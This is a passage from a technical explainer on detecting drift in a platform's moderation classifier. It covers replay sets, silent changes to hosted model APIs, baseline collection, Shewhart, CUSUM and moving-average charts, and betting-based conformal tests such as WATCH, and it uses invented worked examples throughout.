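Records can be incomplete, so the platform also needs to test the classifier directly. A *replay set* consists of archived inputs that the team runs through the classifier again at intervals. These inputs never change, so a systematic change in their outputs must come from the classifier. The platform could proceed as follows:

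1. Archive 3,000 messages from the reference period exactly as they reach the classifier, before its own input processing.
2. Choose most of them at random, and add some with scores just above and just below the threshold.
3. Run the whole set twice on the first day and store every score and decision.
4. Run it again every day, through the same servers as the live messages and at varying hours.
5. Compare the new outputs with the stored ones, message by message.

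If the team archived cleaned text instead, the replay would bypass the cleaning code and miss any change to it. Messages near the threshold help because a small change in the classifier will alter their decisions first. The two runs on the first day show how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed. A classifier running on the platform's own computers should give identical scores, apart from rounding, so even one changed decision is worth investigating. With 3,000 random messages, a change that affects one decision in 1,000 has a 95% chance of altering at least one of them.

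The message-by-message comparison matters because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of predictions from commercial classifiers, includes those from Amazon's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Between 2020 and 2022, about 10% of the service's predictions on a set of film reviews changed, while its accuracy changed by only about 1%.

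The replay outputs and the live flag rate together give four cases:

| | Live flag rate unchanged | Live flag rate changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Replay outputs unchanged** | No sign of a change in the classifier or the inputs | The inputs have changed |
| **Replay outputs changed** | The classifier has changed, and a change in the inputs may be hiding its effect | The classifier has changed, and the inputs may have changed too |

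Only the top right cell supports the inference from outputs to inputs. The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because the number on the dashboard looks normal. Suppose an update halves the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, from 90% to 45%, in the same week that the fraud gang doubles the share of harmful messages to 2.25%. The flag rate is then 0.45 × 0.0225 + 0.01 × 0.9775, which is still 2.0%. Without the replay set, the platform would not notice the problem, even though the number of harmful messages it misses would rise from about two a day to about 25.

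When both the replay outputs and the live rate have changed, the team should run the old version of the classifier on the new messages. If the old version still flags 2% of them, the update explains the rise to 3%. If it also flags 3%, the inputs have changed. This test requires a working copy of the old version, which a team that rents its classifier usually will not have.

### Hosted models that change without notice

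Many classifiers run on a provider's computers, and the provider controls the weights and software. The team sends each text through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and receives a score, or it asks a general language model whether the text is harmful. The team can choose a dated version if the provider offers one, but beyond that it can only check whether the classifier has changed.

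Perspective API, a hosted classifier very similar to the platform's, scores how toxic a comment is, and its scores have changed a great deal. Researchers used it to score about 100,000 text fragments before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same fragments in February 2023 and found that the number above the toxicity threshold had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They describe this as a drop of 49%, but the counts give 46%.) A monitor that relied on the service would have reported a large drop in toxicity even if the comments had not changed. The maintainers had told users that they could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks which rely on the service keep a control set, which is in effect a replay set, and rescore it whenever they add a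 model.

Changes to commercial classifiers are common. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran commercial services for speech, sentiment and facial emotion on fixed datasets in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy moved by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes downwards. IBM's speech service lost 7% on spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five".

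The best-known early example with language models is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, although half were prime. OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so a careful customer could have avoided this change by staying on the March version. Model names without a date give less protection. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

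*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether a service's answers come from the same distribution as a reference's. The test compares several answers to each prompt from both sources using maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed weights and against watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) that served Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had published. To look for change over time, a team can use the service's own earlier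 answers as the reference.

The test does not always work so well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. At a significance level of 5%, power near 5% is no better than raising alarms at random. The same study also measured large distances between copies of one model that ran on different software. This matters less to a team that compares a service with its own past, because a change of software is also a change in the instrument.

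Frequent checks used to be too expensive, but newer methods need very little text. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes requests in groups of varying size, so the method averages them over repeated requests and compares two periods with a permutation test. In experiments on open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

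Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints in this way for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 were to models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. The researchers had no ground truth to confirm the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, though one of the two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

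Only 23% of reachable endpoints return probabilities. The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It uses *border inputs*, short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model normally repeats the same first token, but on a border input it alternates, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find these inputs, the method sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference and takes three new samples of each at every check. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier figure, though the endpoints and the detection rule were different. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that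 it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

These probes are sensitive to almost any change, including many that would not affect any moderation decision. They can run every hour to detect changes, but measuring a change's effect on the flag rate requires replaying real messages.

A replay on a hosted language model must also allow for randomness. According to Kaplan, the 2023 comparison of GPT versions found that the same version gave different answers when asked again on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in another. Suppose that replaying 1,000 messages through an unchanged hosted classifier changes 2.8% of its decisions, or 28, with a standard deviation of about five. A later replay would then need about 44 changed decisions to suggest that the classifier itself had changed. An update that altered the decisions on another 1.5% of messages could easily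 go undetected, even though it might remove three-quarters of the flags on a platform that flags 2% of messages. The team can reduce this uncertainty by replaying more messages, classifying each one several times and including many that the classifier flags. Kaplan recommends reporting the smallest change that a test could reliably detect, so that "no change found" has a definite meaning.

If a model's weights are public, the platform can avoid most of this by running its own frozen copy. It can also use the copy to check a hosted service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it against about 100 answers from a local copy. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

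### Collecting the reference data

Once the classifier is frozen, the platform can collect its reference data. The training data are the obvious choice because they are already available and labelled. ING Bank's monitoring software, *popmon*, allows this. In the paper describing it, Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022) argue that a trained classifier needs a fixed reference, because its performance depends on how closely new data resemble the training data, and a reference that moves with the stream may hide a gradual trend.

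Their argument for a fixed reference is sound, but training data make a poor baseline for outputs. A classifier tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on, so its scores on new messages will differ even if the messages come from the same distribution. Teams also often add positives to training data when positives are rare. If half the platform's training messages were harmful, a classifier with the error rates from the launch test would flag 45.5% of them. The baseline should instead come from *held-out deployment data*, which are live messages not used in training.

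The reference period should cover whole weeks. Suppose the platform flags 2.2% of messages on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, an average of 2.0% if every day is equally busy. A baseline collected only from Monday to Friday would be 2.2%. Under the limits described below, about one in six normal weekend days would then raise an alarm for too few flags. Four full weeks would give the platform 56,000 messages but would still miss holidays and seasonal changes, which the team has to handle when it later revises the baseline.

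A stable flag rate does not prove that the period was normal, since the fraud wave might have begun before the monitoring did. A *labelled audit*, in which people label a small random sample, can check this. If the period was normal and moderators label 300 of its 1,120 flagged messages, about 51% should be harmful, with a standard error of three percentage points. During the fraud wave the share would be 67%, so 300 labels are enough to tell the two apart.

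Missed messages are harder to audit. Only one unflagged message in about 870 is harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain three or four harmful ones. Finding 15 would be a clear sign that the miss rate is higher than expected, but if the sample contained three, the true rate could still be well above or below the expected one.

Important groups need their own baselines. Suppose 10% of the platform's messages, or 200 a day, are in Portuguese, and the classifier flags 3.8% of these and 1.8% of the rest. If the Portuguese rate doubles to 7.6%, the overall rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.38%. Limits on the overall rate would catch this on about 6% of days, while limits on the Portuguese rate would catch it on about 45%. However, with only 200 messages a day, the lower limit for the Portuguese rate falls below zero, so no daily count can reveal a drop. The team could pool these messages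 by week instead. Each additional group also increases the risk of false alarms because it adds another test.

### Setting the limits

The simplest way to use the baseline is to calculate a range for the daily flag rate and raise an alarm when the rate leaves it. Walter Shewhart introduced charts of this kind at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing, and they usually place the limits three standard errors from the average. For a baseline rate p and n messages a day, the limits are

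p ± 3 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for the platform is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.313 percentage points. Three standard errors are 0.94 points, so the limits are 1.06% and 2.94%. The platform therefore raises an alarm when 59 or more of the 2,000 messages are flagged, or 21 or fewer.

A normal curve has 0.27% of its area beyond three standard deviations, which would mean one false alarm every 370 days on average. Counts of rare events are slightly skewed, so the exact probability here is about 0.33%, mostly on the high side. On any given day, these limits have a 57% chance of catching a rise to 3%.

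### What a small baseline costs

This calculation treats 2% as the true normal rate, but the platform has only an estimate. If it used a single day of 2,000 messages as its baseline, that day might by chance have had 34 flags, or 1.7%. The upper limit would then be 2.57%, and normal days would exceed it about once a month. If the day had 46 flags instead, the upper limit would be 3.31%, and the chance of catching a rise to 3% on a given day would drop from 57% to 20%. About one normal day in five has 34 or fewer flags, and about one in five has 46 or more.

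The average cost over all possible baselines depends on how much a new day's rate differs from the baseline rate by chance. With m messages in the baseline, the variance of this difference is p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m), as in the calculation for the population stability index, but the limits allow only for the 1/n part. Measured in standard deviations of the difference, they lie at

3 / √(1 + n/m)

With a one-day baseline (m = 2,000), this distance is 2.12, and 3.4% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond it. With a ten-day baseline (m = 20,000), the distance is 2.86, and 0.4% of the area lies beyond it. On average, the one-day baseline therefore multiplies the nominal false-alarm rate by more than twelve, and the ten-day baseline multiplies it by about one and a half.

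Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, derived a formula of the same form for charts of averages, with an additional term because the standard deviation is also estimated. Textbooks commonly recommended 20 to 30 samples of five measurements. With 30 such samples, the false-alarm probability is 0.38% instead of 0.27%. Yet in Quesenberry's simulations, the average wait for a false alarm was 403 samples instead of 370. Short waits become more common, but a few baselines produce limits so wide that the chart hardly ever raises an alarm, and their very long waits pull up the average. For a yes-or-no measurement like the flag rate, *Parameter Estimation and Performance of the p-Chart for Attributes Data* likewise found that false alarms can be far too frequent unless the reference data set is much larger than usual.

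A team will use one baseline for months, so it needs a threshold that is likely to work for that baseline, not just on average over possible baselines. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) describes how to raise the threshold until a chosen share of possible baselines, such as 90%, would meet the intended false-alarm rate. The method uses a *bootstrap*, which imitates collecting new baselines by drawing many artificial ones from the existing data or from a distribution fitted to them. For each artificial baseline, the team compares the threshold it suggests with the threshold it would need for the intended false-alarm rate, treating the original data as the truth. The team then raises the real threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of cases.

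For a single rate, the normal curve gives approximately the same answer without simulation:

| Reference messages | Average daily false-alarm probability with limits at three standard errors | Standard errors needed for a 90% guarantee of at most 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one day) | 3.4% | 4.4 |
| 20,000 (ten days) | 0.42% | 3.3 |
| 56,000 (four weeks) | 0.32% | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.27% | 3.0 |

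With four weeks of data, the guarantee only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a change. If the estimated rate is 2%, the chance of catching a rise to 3% on a given day falls from 57% to about 52%. With one day of data, it falls to about 16%, so the platform would do better to wait and collect more.

### When the normal rate itself varies

Even with a perfect baseline, the limits can also be too narrow, because the formula for the standard error assumes that each message has the same 2% chance of being flagged every day. People write different things on different days, so the underlying rate varies. Suppose it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The total standard deviation of the daily flag rate is then √(0.313² + 0.4²), or 0.51 points. The limits, still 0.94 points from the average, are then only 1.85 standard deviations away, and false alarms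 come about every 15 days instead of every 370.

More messages make this worse. With 200,000 messages a day, the limits would narrow to 1.91% and 2.09%, but the underlying rate would still vary by 0.4 points, so about four normal days in five would raise an alarm. Statisticians call variation beyond what the formula predicts *overdispersion*.

The first remedy is to account for known patterns. The invented weekly cycle, with 2.2% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, has a standard deviation of 0.32 points. It would account for more than half the variance behind the overall standard deviation of 0.4 points. With separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, there would be a false alarm about every 50 days.

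The team can measure the remaining variation between normal days instead of deriving it from a formula. Brugman and colleagues' software divides the reference data into time slots, such as weeks, and calculates the standard deviation of each statistic across them. They warn that such statistics seldom follow a normal curve exactly. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, guarantees only that at least 88.9% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

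If the number of messages varies from day to day, the limits should also be wider on quiet days. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes a chart that does both. For each day i, with flag rate p_i and standard error s_i from the usual formula, the team calculates

z_i = (p_i − p) / s_i

If the formula accounted for all the variation, these values would have a standard deviation of about 1. Laney estimates their actual standard deviation, σ_z, from the average absolute difference between one day's value and the next. Dividing this average by 1.128 gives σ_z, because two independent values from a normal curve differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. The limits for each day are then

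p ± 3 s_i σ_z

The effect can be very large when counts are high. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reproduces 20 weeks of figures from major emergency departments in England's National Health Service, which saw about 280,000 patients a week, 95.3% of them within four hours. The usual formula puts the limits at about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Laney's method gives σ_z = 10.6 and limits of about 94.0% and 96.6%, which contain all 20 weeks.

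For the platform, with 0.4 points of daily variation, σ_z is 1.62 and the limits become 0.48% and 3.52%. False alarms return to about one in 370 days, but the chance of catching a rise to 3% on a given day falls to about 17%. That chance was higher before partly because the earlier limits ignored real differences between days.

Laney's estimate is safest after the team has removed the weekly cycle. It uses only differences between neighbouring days, and most neighbouring days in a weekly cycle are similar, so it understates the variation from that cycle. It also understates variation that builds up slowly over weeks.

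The baseline also needs many days, no matter how many messages each day contains. Four weeks give only 28 daily values, and an estimate of σ_z from so few values is typically off by about a sixth. When every day has the same number of messages, Laney's chart is identical to a standard chart for individual measurements, for which Quesenberry recommends at least 300 measurements, or about ten months of daily values. Few teams will wait that long to start monitoring, but they can begin with provisional limits and recalculate them as normal days accumulate, provided that they check each new stretch of data before adding it to the baseline.

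## Monitoring a continuous stream

Limits at three standard errors control the chance of a false alarm on a single day, but a monitor repeats its test every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows. If each day's test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in N days is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 26% after a month and 97% after a year, and it approaches 100% over time. The Bonferroni correction does not help, because it divides the significance level by the total number of tests, and a permanent monitor has no fixed total.

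A false alarm is almost certain eventually, so the team has to decide how often it can accept one. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the average number of batches until an alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A monitor has one average run length for an unchanged stream, which should be long, and another for each possible change, which should be short. If each day's test is independent and raises an alarm with probability a, the average run length is 1/a days. A daily false-alarm probability of 0.27% gives 370 days, and a 57% chance of catching a rise to 3% gives 1.75 days. Individual waits vary a lot. With an average of 370 days, 8% of monitors raise a false alarm in their first 30 days, and half do so within 257.

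### Three control charts

The three standard control charts can all use the daily value from Laney's method, z_i = (p_i − p) / s, which is the number of standard errors between day i's flag rate and the baseline.

The *Shewhart chart* is the daily check already described, with an alarm when z_i is above 3 or below −3. Suppose the platform's flag rate rises by one standard error, from 2% to 2.31%, or about six extra flags a day. A typical day then has 46 flags, well below the 59 that trigger an alarm. A month of such days would be strong evidence of a change, but the chart uses only the current day's data.

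The *CUSUM chart* (for "cumulative sum"), from the same 1954 paper by Page, does combine them. It keeps one running sum for rises and one for falls, both starting at 0:

U_i = max(0, U_{i−1} + z_i − k)

D_i = max(0, D_{i−1} − z_i − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h, commonly 5. The allowance k is usually half the change the team most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a change of one standard error. In an unchanged stream, z_i averages 0, and subtracting k pulls both sums back to 0. After a rise of one standard error, z_i averages 1, so U grows by about 0.5 a day.

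On the platform, one standard error is 6.3 flags. The sum for rises therefore adds each day's flags minus 43.1 (the normal 40 plus half a standard error) and triggers an alarm above 31.3. Here is one possible run after a rise to 2.31%:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 44 | 51 | 47 | 39 | 50 | 48 | 41 | 53 | 49 |
| Running sum | 0.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 28.2 | 34.1 |

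The alarm comes on day 9, although no single day came near 59 flags. The day after the sum was last at zero is an estimate of when the rise began.

The allowance is half the target change because, for normally distributed measurements, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how much better the raised rate explains a day's data than the baseline does) is proportional to z_i minus half the change, as Bourazas shows in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026). The running sum therefore adds up the evidence for a change, and the reset to zero discards evidence that the stream was normal in the past. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no chart with the same unchanged run length detects the target change faster. With the exact formula for yes-or-no data, the platform would subtract 43.06 flags a day instead of 43.13, so the normal approximation is good enough here.

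Bourazas also gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average run length of one running sum. If the stream has risen by δ standard errors, let d = k − δ and x = 2d(h + 1.166). Then

average run length ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / (2d²)

With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no change, this gives 938 days between false alarms for one sum. The two sums together raise false alarms twice as often, about every 469 days. With δ = 1, it gives a detection delay of 10.3 days. Raising h from 5 to 6 would make false alarms 2.7 times rarer and delay detection by only two more days.

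S. W. Roberts introduced the third chart, the *exponentially weighted moving average*, in 1959. It starts at W_0 = p and updates a smoothed flag rate every day:

W_i = λp_i + (1 − λ)W_{i−1}

With λ = 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on. An alarm follows when W_i leaves the limits

p ± L s √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2i)] )

The term in square brackets narrows the limits in the first days, when W_i has had little time to vary. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the platform's limits settle at 1.69% and 2.31%.

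The following table gives average run lengths in days from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter. These run lengths assume normally distributed daily values and an exactly known baseline. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Flag rate | Change in standard errors | Shewhart | CUSUM | Moving average, λ = 0.2 | Moving average, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
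| 2.00% | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 2.16% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 2.31% | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2.63% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 2.94% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 2.31% in about 10 days, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for large jumps. Many teams run both, and a moving average with λ = 0.4 is a reasonable compromise for those that want only one chart.

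The platform's real delays would differ. Daily counts are slightly skewed and vary more as the rate rises, so the Shewhart chart would detect the rise to 2.31% after about 26 days and raise a false alarm about every 300 days. The CUSUM's delay would hardly change. Ordinary variation between days has a larger effect. With the extra 0.4 points of daily variation in the earlier example, the same rise is only 0.6 standard deviations, and the average delay becomes about 25 days for the CUSUM and 115 days for the Shewhart chart.

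Charts that accumulate evidence also accumulate any error in the baseline. If the normal rate is actually 2.16%, a CUSUM built around 2% raises a false alarm every 38 days. Gandy and Kvaløy's adjustment for estimated baselines also works for these charts. In the textbook's example, with 100 reference values, the adjustment raises L for the moving average from 2.94 to 3.38.

If the team thinks it has fixed the problem that caused an alarm, it can restart the CUSUM with both sums at 2.5 instead of 0 to find out sooner if the fix failed. This head start shortens the average delay in detecting a change of one standard error from 10.4 days to 6.4. When nothing has changed, it shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 days to 430.

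### Many charts, or one test for many features

The platform might want separate charts for each language, country and type of account. With 100 independent Shewhart charts, each with an unchanged run length of 370 days, there is a false alarm about every four days. For all 100 together to give only one a year, each chart needs an unchanged run length of 36,500 days. A CUSUM reaches this with a threshold of about 9.3, and its delay for a change of one standard error increases from 10 days to 19. A Shewhart chart needs limits at 4.2 standard errors, and its delay for the same change increases from 44 days to about 1,400. A team with many charts therefore has a strong reason to choose ones that accumulate evidence. If the charts overlap, for example because many new accounts write in Portuguese, their false alarms tend to coincide, so fewer days have an alarm.

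Another option is to reduce many features to one number per batch. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe a method that researchers at American Express developed for very large data sets. They present it as statistical process control without labels. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data, the reference data and a window of new data into the same number of batches.
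2. Measure the distance between each training batch and a reference batch, for example with MMD.
3. Measure the distance between the same training batch and a batch of new data.
4. Run a paired t-test, which checks whether the differences between these two distances average zero.

The test uses reference batches because some distance measures are positive even for two samples from the same distribution. It therefore checks whether the new data are further from the training data than the reference batches are.

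Working in batches saves a lot of computation, because the number of operations in MMD grows with the square of the sample size and the t-test replaces the permutation test. Tan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation, which let the batched MMD test use 10,000 new inputs and the permutation test only 100. On simulated data with 100 features, they moved the mean of every feature by 0.03 standard deviations. The batched test missed this change 25% of the time and the permutation test 96%. These results do not show how the two tests would compare on the same data.

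Testing each feature separately worked even better for this change. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction never missed it with 87,900 inputs. With 5,000 inputs for each method, they missed it 13% of the time, compared with 52% for batched MMD. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed 98% of changes in which the features became slightly correlated, while the batched method with the Kullback-Leibler divergence detected all of them. Tan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine the p-values of four tests, using past windows for which the correct answer was known. It classified 71% of simulated windows correctly, compared with 57.5% for the best single test, but raised false alarms on 9% of unchanged windows instead of 4%.

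The method is a one-off test of a whole window, although Tan and colleagues call it process control. A team that repeated the test on each new window at their 5% significance level would get a false alarm about every 20 windows. To turn the method into a control chart, the team could standardize the average difference for each window and feed the result into a CUSUM.

### Betting against "no change"

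Control charts make false alarms rare but inevitable. A different kind of test limits the probability of raising any false alarm, however long it runs. The team bets imaginary money against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts with a capital of 1 and makes only bets that would be fair if that hypothesis were true. If the capital grows large, either the team has been very lucky or something has changed.

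Suppose the platform suspects a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3%. For every flagged message it multiplies its capital by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and for every other message by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. At the normal rate the average factor is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the bet is fair. After a day with 60 flags in 2,000 messages, the capital is

1.5⁶⁰ × (0.97/0.98)¹⁹⁴⁰ ≈ 84

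A second such day would bring it to about 7,000. A normal day with 40 flags would instead have reduced the original capital to about 0.02.

Capital of this kind is a *test martingale*: it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected next value always equals its current value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any c > 1,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

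If the team raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Suppose the team stops betting once it has 100. Fair bets cannot raise the average final capital above the starting capital of 1. If the capital reached 100 on more than 1% of unchanged streams, those streams alone would push the average above 1. The 1% limit holds even if the team checks the capital after every message.

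The CUSUM is closely related. For yes-or-no data, its exact form adds the logarithms of the same factors and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

### Conformal p-values

The bet above is fair only if the normal flag rate is exactly 2%. *Conformal p-values* remove the need to know the normal distribution. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a model needs retraining. Each input first receives a strangeness score, which could simply be the classifier's score. The p-value of the nth input is then its rank among all the inputs so far:

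p_n = (number of scores above the newest + θ × number equal to it) / n

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the newest score counts as equal to itself. If a message is the 1,000th and 29 others have higher scores, its p-value is between 0.029 and 0.030.

These p-values rely on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the inputs is equally probable. Independent inputs from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If the stream is exchangeable, the newest input is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team bets that they are not. Vovk and colleagues multiply the capital by

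1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values, ε = 1 a bet on large ones and ε = 0 no bet. Suppose the team chooses ε = −1 and the next four p-values are 0.03, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60. The factors are 1.47, 1.30, 1.40 and 0.90, and the capital grows from 1 to 2.4. No input can multiply it by more than 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 inputs.

The team does not know in advance which way the scores will move. Vovk and colleagues therefore divide the capital equally among the three bets and, before each new input, redistribute 1% of it equally. A winning bet soon holds most of the capital, but the other two always keep enough to recover if the pattern changes.

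Vovk and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching the stream to red wines. Most of their strangeness scores were prediction errors, which require true labels, but one was the distance from an input to the nearest training example, which does not. With an alarm threshold of 100, this label-free score had a median delay of 29 wines, compared with 55 to 720 for the scores that used labels. However, red and white wines are easy to tell apart by their chemistry, so the result does not imply that label-free monitoring is usually faster. They also point out that a model can remain accurate under a moderate covariate shift, in which case a test based on its errors correctly raises no alarm, while one based on the distance score does.

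The drawback of relying on Ville's guarantee is that the capital tends to shrink while the stream is unchanged, and the team must win back the loss before an alarm is possible. In the bet on flags, ten normal days would leave about 10⁻¹⁷ of the original capital. Vovk and colleagues describe two remedies, in which an imaginary new bettor starts with a capital of 1 before every input. The CUSUM version raises an alarm when any bettor's capital reaches c. The *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure* raises one when the bettors' combined capital reaches c. Because the bets are fair, the expected combined capital after n inputs in an unchanged stream is n, so the average run length is at least c inputs. With 2,000 messages a day, c = 740,000 would guarantee an average run length of at least 370 days in an unchanged stream. Both remedies give up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

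Conformal p-values have a second weakness when the team ranks each input against all earlier ones. After a change, the new inputs become part of the comparison set, so later inputs like them gradually stop looking unusual. This is why the capital stopped growing partway through the red wines in some of the wine experiments. A change too small to trigger an alarm early may therefore never trigger one.

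*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, distinguishes two uses of conformal p-values. A single small p-value can identify an unusual message, while a martingale tests whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before. A platform could therefore see several strange messages a day even though the stream has not changed, and the stream could also change without any single message looking strange.

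### WATCH: ignoring changes that the model can handle

A standard conformal martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that adapts to mild covariate shift. Its motivating example is a model that predicts sepsis risk. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, no alarm is necessary. An influx of patients much older than those in the training data could be dangerous, as could a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

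Their method gives each reference example a weight. Let f(x) be the old density of inputs and g(x) the new one. The weight of example i is proportional to g(x_i)/f(x_i), so examples of a kind that has become twice as common count twice as much. The weighted p-value is

p = sum of the weights of examples with a higher score + θ × sum of the weights of examples with an equal score

with all weights, including that of the new input, adding up to 1.

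Suppose there are 100 reference patients, half of them young, and the model's error on a new patient is smaller than its errors on 4 of the young patients and 20 of the old ones. The ordinary p-value is about 0.24. If 80% of patients are now young, each young reference patient has a relative weight of 1.6 and each old one 0.4, so the weighted p-value is (4 × 1.6 + 20 × 0.4)/100, or about 0.14. If only the mix of ages has changed and the weights are right, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and betting against that even spread gains nothing on average.

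The densities are unknown, so WATCH estimates their ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It runs two martingales side by side. One looks only at the inputs, using the distance to the nearest reference example, and when its capital passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate the weights. The main martingale uses the weighted p-values of the model's errors. Together they suggest a diagnosis:

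| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No sign of a change |
| High | Low | A mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| High | High | A covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

The last two diagnoses are not certain. Concept drift can accompany a covariate shift, and the input-only martingale can miss a small shift.

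Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on a mild change. In a survey of medical spending, they made the people in the stream younger and better educated after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model gave each person a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the change, the ranges contained it more often, which made the predictions safer, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the ranges, kept their coverage of the true value at about 90%, and raised no alarm.

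Another experiment brightened some photographs from CIFAR-10 to find when WATCH would stop adapting. With the mildest brightening and more than half the photographs unaltered, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. With medium brightening, WATCH's capital rose but did not reach the threshold. With the strongest brightening and 30% of the photographs unaltered, WATCH also raised an alarm.

To simulate concept drift, they altered the labels in three tabular data sets. They then counted the cases until an alarm and averaged the counts over 200 runs. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tests directly whether the model's error rate has risen. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

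| Data set | WATCH | Standard martingale | Direct test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting barely affected the delay, and both martingales detected changes at least three times as fast as the direct test. Much of this advantage disappeared when all the methods could raise occasional false alarms, with the run length still 20,000. The Shiryaev-Roberts version of WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, while a direct method took 111, 154 and 193 and was much slower to compute.

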